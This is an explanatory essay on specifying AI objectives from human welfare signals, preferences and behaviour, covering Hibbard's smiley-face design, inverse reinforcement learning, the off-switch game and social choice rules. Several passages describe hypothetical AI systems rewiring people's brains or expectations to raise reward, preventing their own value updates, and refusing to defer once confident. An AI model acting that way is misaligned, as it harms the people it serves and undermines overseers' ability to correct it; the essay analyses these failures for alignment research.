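Dopamine helps an animal learn on all of these accounts, which makes it a poor measure of how good things are, so the designer does not need to wait for the debate to be settled. In the bell example, once the animal expects the juice, drinking it produces no burst of dopamine, although the juice is as good as before.

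### Wanting and liking

Scientists used to think that dopamine was the brain's pleasure signal, and according to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, this was the dominant view in the 1980s. It would have appealed to hedonists, who equate welfare with pleasure. But repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive, so if dopamine signaled pleasure, addicts should enjoy each dose more and perhaps need less of the drug, which nobody believed was the case.

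The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish *wanting*, the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts, from *liking*, the pleasure of having it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* summarises evidence for the distinction. Drugs that block dopamine receptors reduced people's desire for more food, cocaine or heroin but did not change their ratings of how pleasant these were. Stimulating the dopamine system can increase wanting without increasing liking. An AI system that maximised a dopamine signal could therefore give people strong cravings for things they did not enjoy, much like the drug Parfit imagined.

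The same review maintains that wanting and liking normally go together, and that they diverge mainly when something interferes with the dopamine system, as addictive drugs do. This is reasonable for everyday life, so dopamine could be useful evidence of liking for a scientist who only observes. It is much weaker evidence when an AI system chooses actions to raise the dopamine signal, because interfering with the dopamine system may be the easiest way to raise it.

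Facial reactions to taste are a signal of liking that people share with other animals. Rats, monkeys and human infants make similar faces when they taste something sweet. Bitter tastes produce a different expression, which is also similar across the three. In the taste reactivity test, researchers count these movements of the mouth and face. The test is about as close as anyone has come to measuring pleasure in a creature that cannot talk. It measures liking separately from wanting because the animal does not have to work for the sugar or choose it.

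Researchers have used the test to find small areas of the brain, called hedonic hotspots, where an injection or a light pulse can make an animal react more strongly to the same sweet taste. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* maps one such area, where drugs, including one that acts on opioid receptors, increased rats' liking of sugar. If the face tracks pleasure, the injected rat is enjoying its sugar more, and a hedonist should count that as a gain. But the result also shows that someone can raise the signal by changing the rat and nothing else in its life. Nor can an observer learn much from a rat's reaction to sugar about whether it is lonely or frightened during the rest of the day.

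### Happiness as prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose defining an agent's happiness at a given step as its prediction error. They don't use reward because adding 100 to every reward would greatly increase the agent's total reward without changing its problem or its best policy. Once the agent has adjusted its expectations, the addition doesn't affect its prediction error.

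Their definition divides into two parts, which they call payout and good news:

happiness = (r − expected r) + γ · (new estimate of the future − expected estimate)

They illustrate it with Mary, who is on a budget flight and gets a free drink just before hearing that the engines have failed. The drink is a small positive reward, but her estimate of future reward falls sharply, so she is unhappy. If Mary had been sure all along that the plane would crash, the announcement would barely change her estimate, and the drink would leave her slightly happy.

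Happiness in this sense can come from good luck or from having expected too little. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because it never expects too little and its luck averages out. They connect this result to the finding that people often return to their usual level of happiness after winning a lottery or having a serious accident.

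The definition is plausible for the feeling of being pleasantly surprised, but it gives bad results as a measure of welfare. Leave the future aside, and suppose that Ana expects 5 and gets 5 while Ben expects 1 and gets 3:

| | Expected | Received | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Ana has the better day and Ben has the higher score. Over a longer period the errors add up in a simple way. If a person's method of estimating the future stays fixed, most of the terms cancel, and over T steps

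Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · δₜ = Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · rₜ + γᵀ · V(end) − V(start)

A system can thus raise the total by giving the person more reward, by starting them with low expectations, or by leaving them with high hopes at the end. The definition would do little harm if the system couldn't influence what people expect, because maximising the total would then be much the same as maximising reward. But a system that talks to people every day does influence their expectations, and it could score well by telling Ben each morning that the day will be awful. This has the same effect as an environment that teaches people to want very little.

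Daswani and Leike do not recommend any of this. They want a definition of happiness for artificial agents, partly in case such agents turn out to matter morally, and they describe their theory as very preliminary. They tested it on data from 18,420 people who played a gambling game on their phones and rated their happiness every two or three rounds. Their model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for a model that treated happiness as accumulated reward. Daswani and Leike call the test inconclusive because the average reward in the game was close to zero, which made prediction error and reward nearly the same.

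### Whether people have a reward function

All these signals are outputs of a person's reward function, which determines which events their brain treats as good. A more ambitious designer could look for the reward function itself. Butlin defines it as a person's innate disposition to give values to stimuli for the purpose of learning. A normal human reward function gives positive values to food, sex and some kinds of social contact, and negative values to injury and illness. It doesn't include ice cream, books or particular friendships, because people have to learn to value them.

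The case for aiming at this function is that, unlike the monk's opinion of gardening, it does not depend on what a person has experienced. A life that scored highly would probably include plenty to eat, little physical suffering and, if social rewards require real relationships, good friends and family. Butlin thinks the goods it would be most likely to lack are knowledge and achievement. But some psychologists and computer scientists hold that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If they are right, a high-scoring life would include knowledge and achievement too.

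Butlin gives three reasons for doubt. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent receives its reward from the environment, but an animal's brain has to generate reward from what the animal sees and feels. So if the learner is a part of the brain, stimulating another part could give it a very high reward. The relation between pleasure and reward is also uncertain. If they are the same, any sufficiently pleasant life would score highly, including life in the experience machine.

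The third doubt is whether people have a single reward function. It is widely accepted that the brain has several systems for learning values, and they may not all use the same rewards. Suppose one of Ben's systems gives another hour of the feed a value of 3 and a second system gives it −2. Whether the feed is good for him then depends on how much each system counts, which we could not learn by recording both. Reinforcement learning may even be the wrong model of how people come to value things, in which case there is no reward function to find. This objection is serious because better equipment would not resolve it. Until someone shows that the systems share one function, any reward function a designer reports finding will partly reflect the designer's choice of how much each system counts.

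### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

Hibbard proposed a full version of this approach, defended it for years and then gave it up. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that no set of laws could control a machine much more intelligent than people, because laws are always ambiguous and the machine would look for loopholes like a brilliant lawyer. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this ability into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour. These machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth.

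He already saw that a machine built to maximise average happiness might score better when unhappy people died. If one person is at 8 and another at 2, the average is 5, and it rises to 8 when the second person dies. He took as his model a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised a different problem in a draft chapter. He asked whether a network trained to recognize smiling people would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as one, and whether a superintelligence containing such a network would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused him of preferring drama to reason. Hibbard wrote that even simple networks can learn to tell a smiley from a human face, and that the scenario assumes a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too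 stupid to make that distinction.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that a system can see a difference without treating it as important. Suppose the training pictures show smiles, frowns, cats and boats. A rule that counts only real human smiles fits all of them, but so does a rule that also counts smiling molecules, because none of the pictures show molecules. Nothing in the data favours the rule Hibbard had in mind, which seemed obvious to him only because he knew what he wanted the machine to do.

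This answers the charge of contradiction, at least against the original design, in which engineers fix the machine's values using what simpler machines have learned. The later machine may understand exactly what people mean by a smile and still have an objective that counts molecules. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, made the same point to Hibbard in *Muehlhauser Hibbard dialogue on AGI* (2012). Hibbard had said that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed but replied that "capability does not imply motivation".

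Yudkowsky's second objection would hold even if engineers trained the recogniser on more cases until it identified smiles exactly as Hibbard would. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it becomes powerful, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles. In 2004 Hibbard had changed the proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would train the machine's definition of happiness, but a powerful machine could manufacture those expressions too.

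In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) accepted that his earlier idea was mistaken. By then the machine's target had become people's long-term life satisfaction, and he wrote that the machine would maximise its reinforcement by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He credited the point to work by the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. He still rejected the claim about tiny smiley faces, but called that argument moot. Hibbard could fairly say that the galaxy of smileys depends on a recogniser making a mistake, but Yudkowsky's example of permanent smiles requires no such mistake and is very close to the error Hibbard admitted.

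A small calculation shows why accuracy doesn't help. Suppose that a sensor correctly reads 7 from Ben on a good day, and correctly reads 10 when an electrode stimulates his brain. Over 30 days:

Good days: 30 × 7 = 210

Stimulation: 30 × 10 = 300

The system chooses the electrode. It would do so even if the operation left Ben at 0 for the first eight days, since the other 22 days would still total 220. Better data would only make the system more confident that stimulation works. In his 2015 book, Hibbard calls this failure corrupting the reward generator.

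### Letting people rate the future in advance

Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) replaced the signal with a judgement. In the first of the new design's two stages, a system observes people and builds a model of the world that includes a model of each person. It takes no action in the world except to report the model. Separate AI assistants of roughly human ability hold the conversations it learns from, and each talks to only one person so none can learn how society as a whole works.

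In the second stage, another system uses the model to choose actions. For each possible future, it lets the modelled version of each person explore that future in an interactive simulation and rate it from 0 to 1. The score of the future is

U(future) = (1/n) · Σ f(u_d(future))

where n is the number of people, u_d is the rating from the model of person d, and f is a curve that flattens as it rises, so that improving a low rating counts for more than improving a high one.

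The crucial detail is *when* the modelled person gives the rating. Hibbard first considered asking the future version of each person how things were going, and saw that this would bring back the old problem, because the system could change people into ones who give high ratings. So he has the model of the person as they are now rate the future from outside. With illustrative ratings for Ben:

| | Good month | Month of stimulation |
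|---|---|---|
| Sum of the signal | 210 | 300 |
| Rating by Ben at the end of that month | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Rating by Ben now, looking ahead | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The good month ranks higher only in the bottom row. Changing Ben's brain next week cannot affect what he thinks of the plan today, so the system gains nothing by making him easier to please.

This partly solves that problem, but Hibbard does not prove that the design avoids all unintended behaviour. He notes that the modelled people see the future without living through it. A brief look at a contented person may not reveal how they came to be contented, and people predict their own enjoyment poorly even in ordinary cases. Present values can also be mistaken, as the monk's were, and a system that served them forever would never learn from what people discover later. Hibbard therefore suggests relearning everyone's values from time to time.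 In his 2015 book, he warns that a system may calculate that it can score better on its current objective by preventing the next update.

The design also loses much of what made reward signals attractive. Babies and dogs cannot explore a simulated future and rate it numerically. Hibbard would have parents or guardians rate futures for young children, and someone would have to rate them for animals, using their own idea of what is good for the animal. For adults, the design now depends on how accurately the system has modelled their values from what they say and do. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) says a weakness of his earlier paper is that it did not mention inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward function it seems to pursue.

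## Inferring utility functions from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, much as economists infer preferences from choices, but it covers long sequences of actions as well as single purchases. In the usual set-up, which Skalse and Abate (2024) describe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the system observes a person's policy and has an accurate model of how the environment responds to each action. It also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how someone with a given reward function would act.

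In the simplest behavioural model, people always take the best available action, so a single mistake leads the system to the wrong conclusion about what they want. If Ana wants to get home quickly but boards the wrong bus, the system has to conclude that she didn't want to get home quickly. Many researchers therefore use models that allow for mistakes.

### The noisy-choice model

Under *Boltzmann rationality*, people might choose any option but choose better ones more often. If Ana is choosing between tea and coffee, the probability that she has tea is

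P(tea) = exp(β · U(tea)) / [exp(β · U(tea)) + exp(β · U(coffee))]

The parameter β measures how reliably she chooses the better drink. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always takes the better one.

Suppose that β = 1 and that the system considers two hypotheses about Ana equally likely. She then chooses tea.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of choosing tea | Prior × chance | Updated probability |
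|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana values tea over coffee by 2 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.441 | 0.77 |
| Ana values coffee over tea by 1 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0.23 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the two, as Bayes' theorem requires. If Ana has tea again the next day, the probability that she prefers it rises to 0.91. If she has coffee instead, it falls to 0.35, below its starting value, because someone who liked tea that much would rarely have coffee, whereas someone who slightly prefers coffee would have tea fairly often.

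Most actions matter for what they lead to, and for these the model replaces U with Q(s, a), the total discounted reward Ana can expect if she takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The system can then learn from Ana's walk to the kitchen as well as from the drink she pours.

In a popular alternative, the *maximal causal entropy* model, people also avoid plans that depend on getting every step right. In Skalse and Abate's example, a traveller takes a direct train even though a route with several connections would be slightly faster if nothing went wrong.

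### Acting while still unsure

A system that has watched Ana for one morning could adopt the likelier hypothesis and forget the other. Daniel Dewey proposed in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that it should keep both. His value learner weights each possible utility function by its probability:

value(a) = Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h)

The outer sum runs over the histories h that might follow action a, and the inner sum over utility functions. After one cup of tea, serving tea is better than serving coffee by 0.77 × 2 − 0.23 × 1, or about 1.3, so the system serves tea. If it could ask Ana and get a truthful answer, it would serve tea only when she wanted it, and its advantage over always serving coffee would be 0.77 × 2, or about 1.53. Asking can therefore raise expected utility by up to 0.23.

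Dewey's formula is safe only if each U is a hypothesis about what people want before the system starts to influence them. If U means whatever they want by the end of the history, the system can score well by making them easy to please. Hibbard relied on people's present judgements to avoid this problem. The formula also requires the designer to specify which utility functions are possible and how behaviour counts as evidence for each.

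*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models the person as a participant in what researchers now call an assistance game. The person and the system receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the person has a reason to teach the system. For example, someone alone in a kitchen would just make dinner, but with a robot watching they might slow down and show it where the pans go.

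*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, applied the idea to a system that a person can stop. Suppose the system is about to serve tea and Ana can make it serve coffee instead. If she always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 1.53 and going ahead is worth 1.3, so the system should wait. But suppose she decides with the same noise as before. She lets the tea come with probability 0.881 if she prefers it and 0.269 if she doesn't, and waiting is then worth

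0.77 × 2 × 0.881 − 0.23 × 1 × 0.269 ≈ 1.29

This is slightly less than the value of ignoring Ana. So uncertainty gives a system a reason to defer to people only while it expects their decisions to be better than its own guess. A system that wrongly became confident about Ana would have no reason to defer to her.

A single person gains nothing by misleading the system, because it is trying to get her what she wants. When several people have conflicting goals, one of them may gain by misleading it. Suppose a system infers how much Ana, Ben and Chloe value each use of the hall and chooses the use with the highest total. If all three are honest, the quiet room has the highest total, 12. But if Ana behaves as though the concert were worth 10 to her instead of 3, the concert's total becomes 13 and she gets her first choice. Ben could do the same, and Chloe could exaggerate in return. Exaggerating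 is harder through actions than through words, since Ana might have to queue for hours to look that keen, but this only limits how much people exaggerate. Even if everyone is honest, the system needs a rule for putting the inferred utilities on one scale before it can add them.

### Finding preferences in physics

All these methods assume that someone has told the system which objects in the world are people and which of their movements count as choices. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to avoid this assumption. He models the world as a cellular automaton, a collection of cells, each in one of finitely many states, with a rule that determines every cell's next state. No cells are labelled as people. The world contains only structures, where a structure is any finite set of cells with their current states.

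To find out what a structure s wants at time t, Oesterheld asks what goal would explain its being there:

P(u | s, t) = P(s, t | u) · P(u) / P(s, t)

Here u is a utility function that scores entire histories of the world. P(s, t | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen to put s in that place at that time. A structure gets a high probability of having a goal if it serves that goal unusually well, but not if most other structures would serve it just as well. An animal therefore doesn't count as wanting to increase entropy merely because entropy increases around it. P(u) is the prior plausibility of the goal, and Oesterheld suggests a prior that favours functions with short descriptions.

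The structure's welfare is the probability-weighted sum of the utilities:

W(s, t) = Σ P(u | s, t) · u(h)

where h is the actual history. Suppose a structure has a 0.7 probability of a utility function that gives this history 10, a 0.2 probability of one that gives it −5, and a 0.1 probability of one that gives every history 0. Its welfare is 7 − 1 + 0 = 6. For Ana's tea, the probabilities expressed ignorance about a fact. Oesterheld thinks there is no such fact here, because the physical structure is all that exists, so the weighted sum is simply what he means by the structure's welfare.

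The quantity to maximise is then the total over all times and all structures:

Total = Σₜ Σₛ W(s, t)

The sum includes rocks and patches of empty space. Oesterheld expects that the only utility functions with high probability for these will be ones that give every history the same score, and such functions don't affect any decision.

Oesterheld's proposal comes closer to a complete specification than any other discussed here, and it needs no list of people or table of preferences. It leaves many gaps, and Oesterheld acknowledges most of them. The prior is subjective. P(s, t | u) depends on what a rational agent would choose, which decision theorists still dispute. Nobody could compute the total, because it covers every possible structure and utility function and would require information about every particle in the world.

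The total may also have no definite value, because an infinite sum can grow without limit or depend on the order of its terms. Suppose welfare at successive moments is 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, the terms give a sum that approaches about 0.69. If the same terms are added with two gains before each loss, the sum approaches about 1.04. Oesterheld suggests comparing two histories term by term and adding the differences. This often helps, but the result can still depend on the order.

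How to compare utilities between individuals is just as unsettled. The functions u and 2u express the same preferences, but 2u counts twice as much in the total. Oesterheld says he will ignore this, or hope that applying the same procedure to every structure makes the result fair. He mentions restricting all utilities to a range such as 0 to 1, but does not argue that this is right.

The sum can also count the same person more than once. Ben's brain is a structure, and so are Ben without his left shoe and Ben together with his chair. If several of these have nearly the same preferences, Ben counts several times. A larger or longer-lived being may also count more simply because it contains more structures. Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that this would be hard to check because nobody can compute the total.

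### Believing that one's preferences are fulfilled

On this account, a person whose life's work has secretly failed is badly off even if they die content. A hedonist would disagree. Oesterheld therefore offers a variant in a short preprint, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, in which happiness is believing that one's preferences are fulfilled. It replaces the utility of the actual history with the utility one would expect from the information in the person's body and brain:

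H(s, t) = Σ P(u | s, t) · E[u(h) | s]

His example is a woman whose main aim is to protect the environment. She has read the statistics, visited the Arctic and talked to experts. If an ideal reasoner would conclude from her memories of what she learned that the environment is in a bad state, the formula gives her a low score.

An ideal reasoner's conclusion can differ from the person's own. Oesterheld imagines a driver who knows facts that imply a 0.01% chance of dying in a crash next year, but who overrates his driving and puts the chance at 0.0001%. He feels safer than the formula implies. The formula also gives old beliefs the same weight as new ones, although people get used to good news. Counting only recent changes in belief would make the account similar to Daswani and Leike's, but it requires a rule for deciding when two structures at different times are the same person.

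The variant reintroduces the experience machine problem for designers. A system could raise the environmentalist's score by giving her forged statistics, as long as such forgeries are rare enough that an ideal reasoner would still trust her memories.

### Opposite values with identical behaviour

So far the system has assumed that people tend to choose what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and confusion. The system observes only the resulting policy, p(R).

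For every planner p there is an opposite planner, written −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A person who competently pursues what they value therefore behaves exactly like a person who competently pursues the reverse of what they value. In Ana's case, a third hypothesis is that she values coffee over tea by 2 but tends to choose the worse drink. Under this hypothesis, the probability that she chooses tea is again 0.881. If the three hypotheses start with equal priors, then after she chooses tea once, this one has a probability of 0.43, the same as the hypothesis that she loves tea, and further observations will never distinguish the two. Their contributions to the expected value of tea cancel, leaving only the contribution of the hypothesis that she mildly prefers coffee, so the system brings her coffee after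 seeing her choose tea.

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the system follows, there is a reward function the person might have for which the loss is at least half the greatest possible loss.

Scientists usually choose among hypotheses that fit the same data by preferring simple ones, but this does little to rule out the hypothesis that Ana pursues the reverse of her values. Measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, the reversed pair is hardly more complicated than the original, since it needs only two extra minus signs. Some useless explanations are simpler than the truth. One is that the person cares about nothing and happens to follow this policy. Another is that the person gets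 a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do, which makes all their behaviour perfectly rational.

A sensible description of Ana would have to include her biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the sensible description longer than the useless ones. They present this as a conjecture, because proving it would require a formal definition of "sensible", and their measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language. The reversal holds without the conjecture, and it is enough to show that a system can't use simplicity to determine whether Ana likes tea.

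People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so the problem is not hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which do not come from observation. The Boltzmann model contains such an assumption, since requiring β to be positive rules out a person who favours the worse option.

### What unlimited data leaves open

If the designer accepts that assumption and it is true, identifiability becomes a mathematical question, which Skalse and Abate answer for the standard models. If people are Boltzmann-rational, unlimited data reveals enough to rank every possible policy correctly in the environment where the system observed them. People who never made mistakes would reveal less, because their choices would show which action is best but usually not how the others compare. Boltzmann-rational people make small mistakes more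 often than large ones, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how much worse the other actions are.

The good result depends on staying in the same environment. Suppose Ana's bus arrives early half the time and late half the time, and her behaviour shows that taking it is worth 5 to her on average. All three of these reward functions fit:

| | Early | Late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana likes arriving early | 10 | 0 | 5 |
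| Ana doesn't care | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ana likes arriving late | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The difference has no practical consequences while the timetable stays the same. But a powerful system could change the timetable, and Ana's behaviour doesn't show how it should do so. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee a good result after any change in how the environment works, however small. This is a serious limitation for a system meant to improve people's circumstances.

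A similar problem affects the discount factor. Suppose Ana's discount factor is 0.9. If her reward function contains a charge of 90,000 for entering some state and a refund of 100,000 for leaving it one step later, the two cancel, because 0.9 × 100,000 = 90,000, so her behaviour is the same with or without them. To a system that uses a discount factor of 0.91, the same pair is worth 1,000, which may outweigh everything else she cares about.

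Hidden entries like these also explain why a slightly wrong behavioural model can be harmful. Skalse and Abate measure the error in a learned reward function on a scale from 0 to 1 that tracks how much a system could lose by maximising that function. A wrong β does no harm, since it only rescales the rewards. But if the designer is wrong by any amount about Ana's discount factor, or about how the environment responds to actions, the theorems allow errors of 0.5 or more, and at 0.5 the learned function is almost unrelated to the true one.

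These worst-case results show that a small mistake can produce a large error, but not how often it will. A system with sensible priors might never consider a hidden charge of 90,000. Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small changes in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors, but they note that the proof depends on people who are almost indifferent to everything, who are probably rare. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people did cause large errors, but better models reduced them. The theorems are a good reason to test an approximately correct model before relying on it, but they give less reason to expect that using one would be disastrous.

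People's discounting is probably wrong for the standard models in kind as well as in degree. Psychologists find that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), and this makes their preferences change as time passes. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership that costs 1, exercise that costs 16 and a later benefit of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at home:

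−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

At the gym door it no longer does:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Someone who plans at home to exercise, but doesn't foresee changing their mind at the gym door, buys a membership and goes home without exercising. Someone who foresees the change never buys one, and a third person might stick to the original plan. A system that assumes ordinary discounting would have to treat the unused membership as a mistake or conclude that the buyer enjoys owning it. Even with unlimited data and an exact model of how the person discounts, a system may be unable to work out the best policy for the same rewards under ordinary discounting. The designer must also choose which preferences the system should serve, because the person wants different things at home and at the gym door.

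### Mistaking means for ends

People's choices also depend on their beliefs about what leads to what. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them but eat them for her health, in which case she would be better off with a healthier ice cream.

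Marklund and colleagues construct a case where rewarding a system for means as well as ends is disastrous, even though people who reach their ends pass through the means. The system moves between three states. An ordinary state gives a reward of 0 and is hard to leave. From there the system can reach an unpleasant intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1, and either stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M, and the system then returns to the ordinary state.

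Let M be 100, and let the chance of leaving the ordinary state be 1 in 100 at each step. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward function gives the intermediate state 5, because people value being there on the way to the goal. By the learned function, staying there earns 5 per step, while repeating the full round earns only about 1.03. The system therefore stays, and the person gets −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

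The learned function gives the bonus again at every step. A penalty of the same size whenever the system leaves the state would remove the attraction, but the function has none. According to Marklund and colleagues, the danger arises when a system can't return often to the states people really value, but can return often to a state that is poor in itself and valuable only as a means.

Standard methods can produce this error even without bad data. Suppose people compare two short clips of behaviour partly by where each clip leaves them, but the learner assumes that they judge only the rewards within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step and the comparisons link all the states, a system with unlimited data learns each state's *value*, which includes everything people expect to follow from it, instead of its reward.

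They find signs of the same error in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent trained on a learned reward function had to climb a ladder on the way to fetching a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that had learned to value the one-minute successes might repeat them forever, since a cured patient would stop coming. The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state example, so we don't know how often this happens in practice. But people constantly do things for the sake of something else, and a system that learned that Chloe values the quiet room might keep her revising and never let her sit the exam.

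### Assumptions that restore identification

The assumptions needed depend on which gap the designer wants to close. To rule out reversed values, the designer must assume something about the planner, such as that people choose better options more often. To rank all policies in a familiar environment, it is enough to also assume that the Boltzmann model is correct apart from β, and that the system knows the person's discount factor and how the environment works. Skalse and Abate show that a designer who wants only the best policy doesn't need to know the exact form of the noise, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation.

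If the system will act in a changed environment, it needs to have observed people in varied environments. If Ana can choose between a bus that is usually early and one that is usually late, she will soon show which she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that watching optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics would remove this ambiguity, but not the ambiguity about the planner. To separate means from ends, the behavioural model must include people's beliefs about what will happen after each choice.

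A designer could also try to learn the planner from data. One method starts with a planner that is close to noisily rational and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call this promising, but it works only because the starting point already favours sensible explanations. The designer could also use people's own judgements about when someone is being irrational, but these vary. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another study some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. The designer would have to decide whose judgements to use and when to ask for them.

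Some of the assumptions have to be about welfare itself. Even a system that models the memory loss of the amnesiac with two toasters can't infer from his choices whether he minds the shocks. It has to assume that electric shocks are bad for people.

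## Putting different individuals' utilities on one scale

Even if the system knows exactly how Ana, Ben and Chloe would choose among all possible gambles, it can't add up their utilities without first choosing a unit for each person. Their preferences don't determine these units, and the choice can change which option has the highest total. In the hall example, the quiet room has the highest total, 12. If the system multiplies all of Ana's numbers by 5, they describe her preferences just as well but count five times as much in the total. The concert then has the highest total, 18, against 16 for each of the other two uses.

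Even so, people seem to compare each other's gains all the time. When someone gives up a seat to a passenger on crutches, they assume the passenger will gain more than they themselves will lose. A designer who wants to add up utilities has to find a basis for such comparisons outside people's preferences.

### What different rules need to compare

How comparable people's utilities must be depends on the rule for combining them. If the system adds 5 to all of Chloe's numbers, all three totals rise by 5, so the quiet room still has the highest total. But the addition changes the result under maximin, which ranks each option by the utility of the person worst off under it. Originally, the lowest utility is 0 for the concert, 2 for the class and 1 for the quiet room, so maximin picks the class. After the addition, these figures are 3, 2 and 1, so maximin picks the concert.

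Replacing Chloe's 10 with a 5 has the opposite effect. The 5 is still the highest number in the table, so the order from worst off to best off stays the same, and so does the maximin choice. But the highest total moves from the quiet room to the class. Adding utilities therefore requires a common unit for gains and losses, while maximin requires only that the system can tell who is worse off than whom.

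The economist Amartya Sen made this precise by asking which changes to the utility numbers make no real difference, and requiring a rule to give the same answer before and after any such change. Sen, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, and Kevin Roberts then worked out which rules meet this requirement. The table draws on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* and Blackorby and Bossert's *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2004).

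| What the system can compare between people | Changes that make no difference | Rules this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it knows only each person's ranking | Any change that keeps each person's order | One person decides everything |
| Nothing, but it knows each person's spacing | A separate unit and zero for each person | One person decides everything |
| Gains and losses (units) | One unit for all, a separate zero for each | The sum |
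| Who is better off (levels) | Any order-preserving change, the same for all | Maximin, leximin, or the welfare of whoever holds some other fixed rank |
| Who is above or below zero | Any order-preserving change that keeps zero fixed | Counting the people below zero |
| Levels and units (full comparability) | One unit and one zero for all | The sum, leximin and the rank rules |
| Levels, units and a natural zero (ratio scale) | One unit for all, zero fixed | All of these, and sums of square roots or other powers |

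Leximin is maximin with a tie-break. If the worst-off people are equally well off under two options, it compares the next worst-off, and so on. When utilities are fully comparable, a theorem by Robert Deschamps and Gevers narrows the designer's choice of rule. Suppose there are at least three people, and the rule treats them alike, counts any gain that harms nobody as an improvement, ignores people whom a choice doesn't affect, and doesn't always favour whoever is best off. Then the rule must either be leximin or rank options by the sum of utilities, though the theorem doesn't settle how to break ties between equal sums.

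Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use a similar table for an AI system that makes decisions for a whole society. They prove that if the system has an accurate enough model of the world, some policy will come close to maximising social welfare. They consider which row of the table is correct to be a philosophical question outside their scope, so their guarantee applies only after someone has answered it.

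### Arrow's theorem

The first row of the table is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow considered rules that take everyone's rankings of the outcomes and produce one ranking for society. He asked for five things:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Society's ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does society.
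- Society's ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people rate those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No one person's strict preferences always settle the matter.

Arrow showed that if there are three or more outcomes, no rule that uses only people's rankings does all five. Majority voting, for example, can make society's preferences circular. Suppose Ana ranks the uses of the hall A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

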